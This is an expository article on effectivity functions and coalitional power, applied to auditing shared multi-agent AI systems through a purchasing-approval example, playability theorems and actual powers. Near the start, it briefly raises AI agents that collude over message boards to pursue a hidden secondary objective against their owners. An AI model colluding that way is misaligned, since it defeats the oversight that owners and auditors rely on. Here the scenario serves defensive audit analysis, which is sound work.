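# Coalitional power in multi-agent AI systems and effectivity functions for auditing them

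## Coalitions, game forms and effectivity functions

An effectivity function lists, for every group of participants in a procedure, the sets of outcomes within which the group can guarantee the final result will fall, whatever everyone else does. Game theorists and social choice theorists (who study how individual choices add up to collective decisions) developed the concept for committees, elections and legal rights. It describes only the participants' power, not their preferences.

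An auditor of AI systems may find that omission useful. Suppose that several organisations share a system, and each runs an AI agent on it, a program that acts on its owner's behalf. One agent orders goods, agents of other organisations check the orders, and all payments come out of one budget. The auditor can read the system's rules, which specify which agent may propose a payment, which may approve it, and how many approvals release the money. The auditor cannot read the agents' aims, and an agent may pursue a different aim from the one its owner declares. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion among agents that run on large language models, starts from the possibility that agents coordinating over message boards will pursue a secondary objective. It also identifies the need for an efficient way to work out what would have happened if some subset of the agents had acted differently.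 The system's rules determine the answer for every subset, and an effectivity function summarises the answers in one list.

### Agents, outcomes and game forms

An *agent* is any human or AI that chooses an action in the system. A *coalition* is any set of agents, whether or not they have agreed to act together. A single agent counts as a coalition, and so do two agents that have never exchanged a message, because the theory concerns what they could bring about if they did coordinate. An *outcome* is one of the mutually exclusive results in which the system can end. The analyst decides how finely to distinguish outcomes. For example, paying a vendor today and paying the same vendor tomorrow may count as one outcome or two, and the list of powers will differ accordingly.

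A *game form* specifies only the rules of a game: a finite set N of agents, a non-empty set of actions for each agent, a set O of outcomes, and a function g that takes one action from every agent and returns an outcome. *The representation of alienable and inalienable rights* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2009) describes it as a game without any information about the players' payoffs, and credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with first using the concept, in 1973.

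A game form becomes a game when we add a *preference profile*, which gives every agent's ranking of the outcomes. If ties are allowed, an agent can rank three outcomes in 13 ways, so three agents have 13³ = 2,197 possible profiles. An auditor who knows the rules but not the agents' preferences has the game form, but cannot tell which of the 2,197 possible games the agents are playing.

The powers an audit identifies depend on which actions the game form includes. *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) models legal rights, so it admits only strategies that break no law, for both coalitions and individuals. An auditor has reason to include any action an agent can take in practice, such as sending a payment without approval, even if the operating manual forbids it. Otherwise the audit lists the powers that agents would have if they all obeyed the manual.

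### What it means to force a result

A coalition C can force a set X of outcomes when its members have a joint action (one action for each of them) that keeps the result inside X whatever the other agents do. The effectivity function E assigns to each coalition C the collection E(C) of all the sets that C can force:

X ∈ E(C) if and only if there is a joint action a of C such that, for every joint action b of the agents outside C, g(a, b) ∈ X.

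*Beyond Ability* (2026), a paper on the logic of power, states the condition in the same form. The order of its two halves is essential, because the coalition fixes a first and a must then work against every b. Game theorists call this *alpha-effectivity*, and "can force" has this meaning here unless otherwise noted.

If E(C) contains a set, it also contains every superset of that set. A joint action by C that keeps the result inside X also keeps it inside any Y that contains X. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026), in *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames*, explain that alpha powers record guarantees, and a guarantee of something precise is also a guarantee of anything vaguer. Forcing a smaller set is therefore a stronger power. To specify E(C) for a finite system, we need only list the minimal sets that C can force, since the rest are their supersets.

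A coalition that can force {x, h} can guarantee that the result is x or h. It may not be able to choose between them, or to guarantee x at all.

Some entries are the same in every system. Every coalition can force the whole set O, and none can force the empty set, because the result has to be some outcome. All the agents together can force any non-empty set if each outcome results from at least one combination of actions; Peleg builds this into his definition. Whether any game form could produce a given list depends on other conditions, which concern how the powers of different coalitions relate to each other.

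### A purchasing system under two approval rules

In a small example purchasing system, a buying agent B proposes to pay vendor x, to pay vendor y, or nothing. Two reviewing agents, R1 and R2, belong to other organisations, and each approves or refuses. All three agents choose at the same time. There are three possible outcomes: the system pays x, pays y, or holds the money (h). It holds the money if B proposes nothing or if the proposal lacks the approval it needs. A payment needs at least one approval under Rule 1 and both under Rule 2.

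There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations of actions, few enough to check by hand. Under Rule 1, B alone can force {h} by proposing nothing, because the outcome is then h whatever the reviewers do. If B proposes x, the outcome is x when at least one reviewer approves and h when both refuse. This guarantees {x, h}, but that adds nothing new because {x, h} is a superset of {h}. B cannot force {x}, because B cannot prevent both reviewers from refusing.

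R1 alone has less power under Rule 1. If R1 approves, the outcome is x, y or h, depending on whether B proposes x, y or nothing. If R1 refuses, R2 may still approve, so all three outcomes remain possible. The only set that R1 can force is therefore {x, y, h}, which every coalition can force. The two reviewers together can force {h} by both refusing, but they cannot force a payment, since B may propose nothing.

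Under Rule 1, B and R1 together can force any outcome. If B proposes x and R1 approves, the system pays x whether R2 approves or refuses. They can force {y} in the same way if B proposes y, and {h} if B makes no proposal.

Rule 2 changes this last result. If B proposes x and R1 approves, R2 may now refuse, so the joint action of B and R1 guarantees only {x, h}. The pair can force only {h} and its supersets. R1 can now force a hold alone, because a single refusal is enough. A payment is certain only when B proposes it and both reviewers approve.

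| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force, Rule 1 | Smallest sets it can force, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | {h} | {h} |
| R1 | {x, y, h} | {h} |
| R2 | {x, y, h} | {h} |
| R1 and R2 | {h} | {h} |
| B and R1 | {x}, {y}, {h} | {h} |
| B and R2 | {x}, {y}, {h} | {h} |
| B, R1 and R2 | {x}, {y}, {h} | {x}, {y}, {h} |

The table shows an auditor a different danger under each rule. Under Rule 1, B needs only one reviewer's help to send money to a vendor of its choice. Under Rule 2, B needs the help of two reviewers, but any one of the three agents can block every purchase. Both findings hold whether or not B wants to favour a vendor or R2 wants to obstruct purchases.

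The two rules also grant the same amount of power, measured by the number of entries, but they distribute it differently among coalitions. Seven non-empty coalitions and seven non-empty sets of outcomes make 49 pairs (C, X), and under each rule C can force X in 31 of them.

### Order of moves and beta-effectivity

In a real purchasing system, the reviewers would probably see the proposal before deciding. Each reviewer's action would then be a plan, such as "approve x, refuse y", but the table would not change. Two reviewers who approve only x can guarantee an outcome in {x, h}, but this gives them no new power because they could already force {h}. A single reviewer under Rule 1 still cannot exclude any outcome, because the other reviewer may approve everything.

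So two different game forms can have the same effectivity function. McQuillin and Sugden explain why rights theorists wanted such a coarse description. A game form for two people haggling over a price has to specify every offer, counter-offer and message they could exchange, although many different protocols respect the same right of free contract.

Sometimes, though, the order of moves changes what players can force. Peleg gives an example with two people who each put on a white or a blue shirt. If they choose simultaneously, each can force the colour of their own shirt but not whether the shirts match. If the second person sees the first one's shirt before choosing, the possible outcomes are the same, but the second person can now copy the first and so force the set {both white, both blue}.

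That power has a counterpart in the simultaneous version under a weaker definition. A coalition is *beta-effective* for X if, for every joint action of the others, it has a reply, which may depend on that action, that puts the result in X. When both people choose shirts simultaneously, the second person is beta-effective for a match, since each colour the first might pick has a colour that matches it. The second person is not alpha-effective for a match, because no single colour matches both colours the first might pick. Alpha-effectivity implies beta-effectivity, because a joint action that works against everything the others might do is also a reply to each of their joint actions, but the shirt example shows that the converse is false.

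In an audit, the difference between the two definitions lies in what an agent knows about the others' decisions when it commits. An agent that can read those decisions first has the stronger position, and the auditor should include this in the game form, as Peleg does with the second shirt-wearer, before computing what the agent can force. In the purchasing system, the two definitions yield the same table. Under Rule 2, for instance, the agents outside any coalition of one or two can always bring about a hold, so every set for which such a coalition is effective, in either sense, must contain h. The coalition can also force {h}, so both definitions make it effective for exactly the sets that contain h.

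### Where the concept comes from

The concept comes from cooperative game theory, which takes coalitions as its basic unit. In the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a *characteristic function* assigns to each coalition S a number v(S), the total payoff that its members can secure and then divide among themselves. A single number is enough only if players can transfer payoff to one another like money. Around 1960, Robert Aumann and Bezalel Peleg developed a theory for games without such side payments. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, replaced the number with a set of payoff vectors, each listing an amount for every player. A coalition is effective for a vector if it can guarantee each of its members at least the amount listed.

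Aumann defined alpha and beta versions of this. In his setting, coalitions may randomise over their actions and players judge outcomes by expected payoff. The two versions then agree in every two-player game, but he constructed a three-player example in which they differ. Alpha seemed to him more straightforward at first, but he suspected that beta might matter more. When the same game is repeated forever, the beta version gives the payoffs that no coalition can upset.

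Rosenthal (1972), in *Cooperative games in effectiveness form*, took effectiveness itself as the starting point. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, credit him with stressing how much cooperative games need such a notion. Vartiainen (2011), in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium*, describes the form that models in this tradition have taken: there is a current outcome, each coalition has a set of outcomes to which it can move from there, and preferences are specified separately. Being able to move to an outcome is different from being able to force it, which is what an effectivity function records. Suppose that under Rule 1 B has proposed x, R1 has approved and R2 has refused. R1 can bring about a hold by withdrawing its approval, provided that the others do nothing. But R1 cannot force {h}, because R2 might approve.

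Effectivity functions also emerged from the theory of rights. In the 1970s social choice theorists disagreed about how to represent the decisions reserved to each person, and some proposed representing them through the decision procedure, without reference to preferences. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors gave one such account in 1981. As Peleg and Peters (2010) summarise it in *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms*, a right is a pair of a coalition and a set of social states, and the coalition has the right if it is legally entitled to a final state within the set. Peleg remarks that a system of such rights is essentially an effectivity function.

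He works out the list for a story of Gibbard's, in which Angelina may stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge, and both partners must consent to a marriage. Angelina alone can force "single". Edwin alone can force only the set {single, judge}, because he can turn Angelina down but cannot stop her from marrying the judge. Similarly, the judge can force {single, Edwin}. If both men refuse, the outcome must lie in both sets, so together they can force "single". Edwin's power is a veto over one outcome. No agent in the purchasing system has this kind of veto as its strongest power.

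The term "effectivity function" comes from voting theory. In *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, Moulin and Peleg (1982) considered committees whose members can coordinate their votes. They defined the function as a relation that specifies, for each coalition and each set of outcomes, whether the coalition can force the result into that set. They used it to study when a committee has an outcome that no coalition is both willing and able to replace.

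McQuillin and Sugden say that an effectivity function differs from the older theory's characteristic function as a game form differs from a game. In each case, the first is defined by outcomes instead of payoffs. This matters to someone who cannot see the payoffs, as the purchasing system shows. Suppose that under Rule 1, paying x is worth 10 to B and 2 to R1, paying y is worth 4 to B and 6 to R1, and a hold is worth nothing to either. If B and R1 can transfer money to each other, the most they can guarantee themselves is a total of 12, by paying x. If R1 instead dislikes x so much that paying it is worth −20 to R1, the best guaranteed total falls to 10, from paying y. The characteristic function has changed although the system's rules have not, while the entry for B and R1 in the effectivity function is still {x}, {y} and {h}.

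Bergin and Duggan, in *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*, generalize this complaint to models of negotiation that start from what coalitions can earn. Such models mix the physical situation with people's preferences, so their bargaining rules vary with those preferences, unlike the rules in a constitution, a legal code or a company's charter. The models therefore give little help to a planner who does not know the preferences. Bergin and Duggan also cite Rosenthal's objection that the payoff-based function gives a "restricted view of threat possibilities", since it can hide what outsiders can do to a coalition.

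## Which lists of powers a system can have

The operator of a shared system might give an auditor a table of what each organisation's agent can guarantee, alone or with others, before the auditor has seen the rules behind it. Some tables contradict themselves, because no set of rules could give the coalitions all of those powers at once. An effectivity function is *implementable* if some game form gives every coalition exactly the listed powers, and a short set of conditions determines which lists are implementable.

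### Five conditions

Some of the conditions mention the *empty coalition*. It has no members to act, so it can force a set only if every combination of the agents' actions produces an outcome in that set. The smallest set it can force is therefore the set of all outcomes that can occur. The coalition N contains all the agents, and their joint action determines the outcome.

Kroupa and Teheux (2014), in *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power*, give the conditions in the following form, where O is the set of all outcomes and O∖X is the set of outcomes outside X:

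- No coalition can force the empty set: ∅ ∉ E(C).
- Every coalition can force the full set: O ∈ E(C).
- A coalition that can force a set can force every larger set: if X ∈ E(C) and X ⊆ Y, then Y ∈ E(C).
- The function is *superadditive*: if C and D have no common member, X ∈ E(C) and Y ∈ E(D), then X ∩ Y ∈ E(C ∪ D).
- The function is *N-maximal*: if O∖X ∉ E(∅), then X ∈ E(N).

The last condition links the empty coalition to the coalition of all agents. Unless the rules alone guarantee an outcome outside X, all the agents together can bring about an outcome in X. Marc Pauly, who built a logic of coalitional power on these conditions in 2002, called a function *playable* if it meets all five.

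Two further properties follow from superadditivity. If a coalition C can force X, it can still force X when new members join, because the newcomers can at least force O, and the overlap of X with O is X. If C can force X, the remaining agents also cannot force O∖X. Otherwise all the agents together could force the overlap of the two sets, which is impossible because that overlap is empty.

The conditions become simpler if every outcome in O can occur. The empty coalition can then force only O, and N-maximality means that all the agents together can force every non-empty set. Peleg's definition includes this assumption, so his theorem needs only superadditivity and the condition on larger sets. An auditor can make the assumption hold by deleting from O any outcomes that can never occur.

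### Why every game form satisfies the conditions

The first three conditions follow directly from what it means to force a set, as explained earlier. The other two need a short argument.

To prove superadditivity, suppose that coalition C has a joint action a that keeps the result in X whatever the others do, and coalition D has a joint action b that does the same for Y. If C and D have no common member, they can play a and b at the same time. The result then lies in X, because a keeps it there whatever D does. It lies in Y for the same reason, so C and D together can force X ∩ Y.

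The argument fails if someone belongs to both coalitions. In the purchasing system with Rule 1, where one approval releases a payment, B and R1 can force {x}, while B and R2 can force {y}. These sets do not overlap, but nothing is wrong with the list, because B belongs to both pairs and can make only one proposal.

N-maximality holds because, if the empty coalition cannot force O∖X, at least one combination of actions leads to an outcome in X, and all the agents together can choose that combination.

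This proof concerns what agents are able to do, so a list of what they are permitted to do may not pass. Peleg gives the example of a taxi driver who has the right to smoke when alone in the car, although a passenger may object. Adding the passenger to the coalition removes a right, whereas adding a member never removes a power. Peleg regards such conflicts as marginal and usually assumes they don't occur. But an auditor who copies entries from a permissions policy may find violations of this kind, which would mean that permissions had been recorded as powers, not necessarily that the system was faulty.

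### Building a system from a list

It is harder to prove the converse, that any list satisfying the conditions comes from some game form, at least when the number of outcomes is finite. Hervé Moulin proved this in 1983. Peleg's 1998 proof also covers infinite sets of outcomes, and Pauly gave another proof. In Peleg's game, each agent announces one coalition to which it belongs and one set that this coalition can force. In Pauly's, each agent chooses a set for every coalition to which it belongs, and the rules group together the agents whose choices agree. Baston and Capretta, in *Game Forms for Coalition Effectivity Functions*, simplified Pauly's version to check it with proof-assistant software, and theirs is the easiest to follow.

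Assume that every outcome can occur, and number the n agents from 0 to n − 1. All the agents act simultaneously, and each announces four things:

- a coalition C to which the agent belongs;
- a set X that C can force according to the list;
- an outcome x in X;
- a whole number t, for which the values 0 to n − 1 are enough.

A coalition counts as recognised if every member names that coalition and the same set. Recognised coalitions never share a member, because each agent names only one coalition. If an agent's proposed partners do not all agree, the agent belongs to no recognised coalition and its chosen set has no effect.

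Next, the rules take the overlap of the sets that the recognised coalitions named, or the whole of O if no coalition is recognised. Superadditivity ensures that, according to the list, these coalitions can jointly force the overlap. Since no coalition can force the empty set, the overlap contains at least one outcome.

If the overlap contains several outcomes, one agent chooses among them. That agent's number is the remainder when the sum of all the announced numbers is divided by n. If the outcome x that this agent announced lies in the overlap, x is the result. Otherwise, the result is a default outcome fixed in advance for each possible overlap.

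We can try this with the list for Rule 1, numbering B, R1 and R2 as 0, 1 and 2. Suppose that B and R1 both name the coalition {B, R1}, the set {x}, the outcome x and the number 0. R2 wants y, so it names the coalition {R2}, the set {x, y, h}, the outcome y and the number 2. The numbers add up to 2, so R2 is the picker. But the two sets share only x, so R2's choice of y is invalid and the result is the default, x. Nothing R2 could announce would break up the coalition of B and R1 or add an outcome to the overlap. Likewise, for every entry on the list, if the members of C all announce C and X, the result stays in X.

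The game must also give coalitions no powers beyond those on the list. Suppose C does not include all the agents and X is not among the sets listed for C. Whatever the members of C announce, the outsiders can all reply by naming their own coalition, N∖C, and the full set O. This reply puts no restriction on the result, and it prevents the rules from recognising any coalition that mixes members of C with outsiders. The overlap is then some set Y that C can force according to the list. Y cannot lie inside X, because then the larger set X would also have to be listed for C. So Y contains an outcome z outside X. One outsider announces z and, whatever the other numbers are, chooses its own number so that the remainder points to itself. The result is z, so C cannot force X.

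For instance, R1 might name the coalition {B, R1} and the set {x}, hoping B will join. If B and R2 instead name the coalition {B, R2} and the full set, R1's coalition does not count under the rules, and B or R2 can pick any outcome. R1 alone can therefore force only {x, y, h}, as the list for Rule 1 requires.

The assumption that every outcome can occur is necessary here. If O contained an outcome that the list rules out, the agents could all name the coalition N and the full set, and the picker could announce that outcome. For such lists, Kroupa and Teheux build the game on the possible outcomes alone and then add the impossible ones back.

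### The size of the constructed system

The constructed game proves that a suitable system exists, but it would be impractical to deploy. In Peleg's version, an agent announces a complete selection rule, which picks one member from every non-empty set of outcomes, instead of the single outcome that Baston and Capretta require. There are 24 such rules for three outcomes, 20,736 for four, and about 310 billion for five.

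Under Rule 1, B could name 25 pairs from the list, each consisting of a coalition and a set. Peleg's construction therefore gives B 25 × 3 × 24 = 1,800 strategies, and Baston and Capretta's gives it 132, whereas B has three actions in the purchasing system itself.

Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2009), in *On effectivity functions of game forms*, found a third construction, in which the number of strategies for each player is only linear in the size of the list. In Moulin's and Peleg's constructions, it might be doubly exponential. Their proof uses the solution to an easier problem: a game form can give coalitions at least the listed powers exactly when the list is *weakly superadditive*, which means that sets forced by coalitions with no common members always have some outcome in common.

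This weaker goal needs few strategies because each agent announces only a coalition and a set, and the rules pick any fixed member of the overlap. B then has 25 strategies, one for each pair it could name. In the larger games, agents also announce outcomes and numbers, but only to stop coalitions from gaining powers beyond those on the list. Boros and colleagues prevent this too, while keeping the number of strategies linear.

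### Testing a declared list

Suppose the operator's documentation for the purchasing system lists two powers: B alone can guarantee {h}, and the two reviewers together can guarantee {x}. The documentation is wrong, because no system can have both powers. B is not one of the reviewers, so B and the reviewers could exercise their powers at the same time, and the result would have to be both a hold and a payment to x. Each power is plausible by itself, since B can decline to propose anything and the reviewers control approval.

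The test does not show which claim is false, but the purchasing system's rules do. The reviewers cannot guarantee a payment, because they can only approve one that B has proposed. A writer who thinks of the reviewers as the people who "release payments" could easily overlook this.

The auditor should apply the test differently depending on whether the list is presented as complete. If it is, it must include every consequence of superadditivity. For example, if it gives one agent the set {x, h} and another the set {x, y}, it must also give the two agents together the set {x}, and the list is wrong if that entry is missing. If the list records only some of the powers, the auditor has instead learned that the two agents together can direct money to x, a power nobody had written down.

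Checking pairs of coalitions is enough to find any contradiction in a complete list. With three agents, there are six pairs of non-empty coalitions that share no members, and we need to compare only the smallest sets that each coalition can force. In a partial list, checking pairs can miss a contradiction. Suppose B can guarantee {x, y}, R1 can guarantee {y, h} and R2 can guarantee {x, h}. Any two of these sets overlap, but no outcome belongs to all three. Checking pairs would reveal this contradiction in a complete list, because the list would have to include {y} for B and R1 together, and {y} does not overlap with R2's set.

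This difference also affects how long the check takes. Boros and colleagues report that a program can check in polynomial time whether a complete list is implementable. The right test for a partial list is whether it is weakly superadditive, and deciding that is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. Either check is easy when there are only a few agents and outcomes.

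Passing the test shows only that some system could have the declared powers. The lists for Rule 1 and Rule 2 both pass, so an operator could document Rule 2 while the deployed software runs Rule 1. The documentation would still pass the test, but it would conceal that B needs only one reviewer's approval to make a payment. The auditor has to examine the software to find this out.

A consistent list can still be unsafe. A list in which B alone can force any outcome and the reviewers have no power satisfies all the conditions, since a system that obeys only B would produce it. A list in which only all three agents together can exclude any outcome also satisfies them.

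### Infinitely many outcomes

Pauly stated as a theorem that an effectivity function comes from a game form if and only if it is playable, whether the set of outcomes is finite or infinite. About a decade later, Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini showed in *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* that this is false for some infinite sets. Their counterexample has one agent, and the outcomes are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The agent can force exactly the infinite sets of numbers, and the empty coalition can force exactly the sets that leave out only finitely many.

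This list satisfies all five conditions. No coalition can force the empty set, because it is neither infinite nor missing only finitely many numbers. Both coalitions can force the full set, and a coalition that can force a set can also force any larger set containing it. For N-maximality, if the empty coalition cannot force the numbers outside X, then X must be infinite, so the agent can force it. For superadditivity, removing finitely many numbers from an infinite set leaves an infinite set, and the intersection of two sets that each miss only finitely many numbers also misses only finitely many.

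Yet no game form fits this list. The agent is alone, so each of its actions leads to one particular number, say 7. It could then force {7}, but the list gives the agent only infinite sets. The entries for the empty coalition also rule out a game form. One guarantees that the result is not 0, another that it is not 1, and so on for every number. Each guarantee is acceptable by itself, but together they leave no possible result.

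Goranko and colleagues traced the mistake to a step in Pauly's proof that resembles the one above, in which the members of a coalition all announce the set they want to force. The empty coalition has no members to announce a set, so nothing keeps the result inside the sets listed for it. In the counterexample, the agent can name the full set and pick 1, even though the list guarantees that the result is not 1.

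Their correction adds the condition that one of the sets the empty coalition can force must be contained in all the others. This smallest set consists of the outcomes that can occur. They call a playable function that meets this condition *truly playable*, and they prove that these functions are exactly the ones that come from game forms. An equivalent condition is that whenever all the agents together can force a set, they can also force some single outcome in it. The repaired construction lets agents pick only outcomes that all of them together can force. Peleg's theorem is unaffected because he assumes that every outcome can occur, which makes O the smallest set the empty coalition can force.

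The extra condition always holds when the set of outcomes O is finite. By superadditivity, the empty coalition can force the overlap of any two sets it can force. A finite O has only finitely many subsets, so repeating this step shows that the empty coalition can force the overlap of all these sets. That overlap is the smallest set it can force, which the condition requires to exist. In the counterexample, the process never ends, and the overlap of all the sets is empty.

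An auditor who distinguishes a finite number of outcomes can therefore use the original five conditions. For example, there are finitely many possible payments in whole cents up to a fixed limit. If a system's results have no upper bound, the auditor can group them into finitely many classes, such as "within budget" and "over budget".

### When actions conflict, have uncertain results or run out

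The theorem also depends on what counts as a game form. In *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism*, Li and Ju (2024) argue that the standard model makes three assumptions that are often too strong. Keeping or dropping each assumption separately gives eight classes of games.

| Assumption | What it requires | A case where it fails | Condition on the list |
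|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Coalitions with no common member can always combine their available actions | Two people and one chair: either can sit, but not both | Superadditivity |
| Determinism | Each combination of all the agents' actions has one outcome | Someone tilts a table, and the vase on it may or may not fall | All the agents together can force each possible outcome singly |
| Seriality | Every coalition always has an available joint action | A game of rock-paper-scissors that has already ended | Every coalition can force at least one set |

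Losing independence matters most for the consistency test. *Each of those eight coalition logics…* (Chen and Ju, 2025) describes a ship lock in which Adam operates the front door and Bob the back door, and the two doors cannot be open at the same time. Something similar happens when two buying agents share a budget that covers only one more payment. If a model allows either agent to pay but not both, the first agent can force "payment 1" and the second can force "payment 2". The two sets of outcomes do not overlap, so the test would reject this list of powers even though it describes the model correctly.

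"Can force" is a weaker claim in such a model, because whether an agent can act at all depends on what the other does. Independence holds if the actions are attempts, a remedy that Li and Ju credit to Marek Sergot. Both buying agents can request a payment, and the system must have a rule for what happens if they do so together. If the rule gives the first agent priority, that agent can force payment 1, while the second can guarantee only that one of the two payments goes through. The sets now overlap, so the test applies again, and the list shows an inequality between the agents that the first model left out. Before rejecting a list because two powers conflict, an auditor should check that the actions behind them are requests that agents can always make.

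If determinism fails, even all the agents together may be unable to select a single outcome. In the purchasing system, if the bank sometimes rejects a transfer to x, a proposal from B with both approvals guarantees only {x, h}. We can restore determinism by treating chance, or the bank, as an additional player. Goranko and colleagues prove that this always works for the lists that refuted Pauly's theorem. With one extra player who settles whatever the others leave open, some game form gives every non-empty coalition of the original agents exactly its listed powers. However, the extra player is not an agent whose cooperation anyone can obtain.

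Seriality fails when the system has reached a dead end. In these models, an action is available only if it is part of some combination of actions that has a result. If one agent has no available action, no combination has a result, so no other agent has one either, and the lists of all the coalitions are empty. An agent that is waiting for its turn still has an action, "do nothing", which the analyst should include in the model. Li and Ju point out that seriality holds whenever agents can always do nothing.

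Li and Ju also show that the usual statement of N-maximality fails without seriality. At a dead end, the empty coalition cannot force anything, so the condition wrongly implies that all the agents together can force every set. Li and Ju replace it with a condition that holds in every deterministic game: if C can force the union of X and Y, then either C can force X, or all the agents together can force Y. If the joint action with which C forces the union always leads into X, then C can force X. Otherwise, some combination of all the agents' actions that includes this joint action leads to an outcome in Y, and the agents together can choose that combination.

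Several requirements hold in all eight classes. No coalition can force the empty set, a coalition that can force a set can force every larger one, and a coalition never loses a power by gaining a member. In the standard model the last requirement follows from superadditivity, but without independence it is a separate condition that a list has to satisfy.

Researchers have only recently established when such conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. At the start of 2025, Chen and Ju knew of theorems for only two of the eight classes, the standard one and the one that drops only independence. Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) settle all eight for systems with two agents in *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames*. Their *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) extends the result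 to any finite number of agents for the four classes that do not assume independence. For those four classes, any list that meets the conditions describes some possible system. But the system constructed in the proof may need infinitely many actions even if there are finitely many outcomes, and the paper leaves open whether a finite one always exists.

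## What an effectivity function leaves out

Several systems can share the same complete and correct list of powers, so an auditor who sees only the list cannot tell which system is running.

### A gate with working or broken delegation

Chen and colleagues give the example of a warehouse gate that two AI-driven robots control. The robots send their commands at the same time, and robot a has the higher authority. It can open the gate, close it, or delegate the decision to robot b, whose own commands are "open" and "close". In one version of the system, the gate follows b's command whenever a delegates. In the other, delegation is broken, and the gate closes whenever a delegates, whatever b commands.

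Both versions have the same effectivity function. They differ in the robots' *actual powers*. An actual power of a coalition is the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once its members have fixed a joint action, so each joint action contributes one set and supersets do not count. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* gives both kinds of power for every coalition:

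| Coalition | Sets it can force, both versions | Actual powers, delegation works | Actual powers, delegation broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | {open, closed} | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| a | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |
| b | {open, closed} | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| a and b | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} | {open}, {closed} |

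The only difference is in a's row. When delegation works, a has an action that leaves both outcomes possible. When it is broken, {open, closed} is on a's alpha list only because it is a superset of {open}. We can get the alpha list from the actual powers by adding all their supersets, but we cannot recover the actual powers from the alpha list.

In the broken version, b's commands never affect the gate. The organisation that runs b might believe that its robot sometimes controls it, and neither the alpha list nor b's own actual powers would reveal the mistake.

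Similarly, the list for the purchasing system under Rule 2 doesn't show which agent is the buyer. Rule 2 requires both reviewers to approve a payment, so B, R1 and R2 each have the same entry, {h}, and so does every pair. Suppose that in another system all three agents name x, y or h at the same time, and the system pays a vendor only if all three name it. Its list is identical to the one for Rule 2, but any agent can rule out y while leaving x possible, by naming x. Under Rule 2 only B can do that. R1 can either refuse, which leaves {h}, or approve, which leaves {x, y, h}.

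An agent may have good reason to choose an action that guarantees less than another it could take. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, compares two games with the same alpha-effectivity. In one of them, a player has an extra strategy under which the outcome could be a or c. This strategy doesn't change the player's alpha-effectivity, because the player can already guarantee a, and therefore "a or c". A player who prefers c to a may still use it, hoping for c.

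Actual powers also help to assign responsibility. Ciardelli (2026), in *Inquisitive Action Logic*, distinguishes forcing a result from determining some aspect of it. Alice moulds a clay animal while Bob, without looking, picks a colour for it. Alice determines the shape, because it is open beforehand and any action of hers settles it. If Charlie asked them for a red cat and gets a blue one, he should complain to Bob. By this definition, robot a determines whether the gate opens if delegation is broken, but not if delegation works, because a can then leave the decision to b. An alpha list records that some action of a's settles whether the gate opens, but not whether every action does, which someone investigating an accident at the gate would want to know.

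### Which lists of actual powers are possible

For alpha-effectivity, a short set of conditions determines which lists some game form can produce. Chen and colleagues prove a similar theorem for actual powers in systems with exactly two agents. Four conditions apply to every kind of game they consider:

- The empty coalition has at most one actual power.
- No actual power is the empty set.
- Every actual power of a coalition lies inside some actual power of each smaller coalition within it.
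- Every actual power of a coalition is a union of actual powers of each larger coalition that contains it.

An ordinary game form meets three more conditions, for seven in total. Every coalition has at least one actual power, and each actual power of the coalition of all agents contains exactly one outcome. If two coalitions with no common member have actual powers X and Y, then together they have an actual power contained in X ∩ Y. With two agents, any list of actual powers that meets all seven conditions comes from some game form.

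With three or more agents, the conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient. They compare a coalition only with larger and smaller ones, and with three agents two coalitions, such as {a, b} and {a, c}, can overlap without either containing the other. When a acts alongside b and c, it performs a single action, so the outcomes that a and b leave possible, and those that a and c leave possible, must all be among the outcomes that a's action leaves possible.

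Chen and colleagues give a three-agent list that meets all seven conditions but that no game form produces. Applied to a gate, it gives each agent only the actual power {open, closed}, while every pair, and all three together, have exactly {open} and {closed}. So no agent can settle the result alone, but any two agents always settle it between them. To see why this is impossible, suppose that a and b open the gate with actions a₀ and b₀ and close it with a₁ and b₁, and let c perform any action c₀. The gate opens when the three perform a₀, b₀ and c₀, so b₀ and c₀ together must guarantee that it is open. It closes when they perform a₁, b₁ and c₀, so a₁ and c₀ together must guarantee that it is closed. If they instead perform a₁, b₀ and c₀, the gate would have to be both open and closed.

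A majority vote among three agents produces the alpha list with the same smallest sets, so that list is possible. In a majority vote, two agents who vote differently leave the decision to the third, so each pair also has the actual power {open, closed}, which the impossible list omits.

No one yet knows whether conditions on the powers alone can identify every possible list of coalitional powers for three or more agents in ordinary game forms, or whether the conditions must refer to the underlying actions. An auditor can calculate actual powers from a system's rules, but has no complete test, based on the powers alone, of whether a declared list is possible.

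Ciardelli solves the problem for lists that cover only single agents. With two or more agents, such a list is possible exactly when every agent has at least one actual power, the union of an agent's listed sets is the same for every agent, and any choice of one set per agent has an outcome in common. For a finite system, we can build the game much as we did for alpha lists. Each agent announces one of its sets and a number, but the remainder now selects an outcome instead of an agent. If that outcome does not lie in all the announced sets, the result is a default outcome that does. Announcing a set keeps the result inside it, and the other agents can still reach any outcome in it by announcing sets that contain that outcome and choosing numbers that make the remainder select it. The construction does not extend to coalitions, whose powers constrain each other when the coalitions overlap.

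### Seeing the other agents' decisions first

The two people choosing shirts were in the same position as players of matching pennies, who each show heads or tails. Player 1 wants the coins to match and player 2 wants them to differ. Neither player is alpha-effective for {match} or {differ}, but both are beta-effective for both sets, because a player who sees the other's coin before choosing can bring about either outcome.

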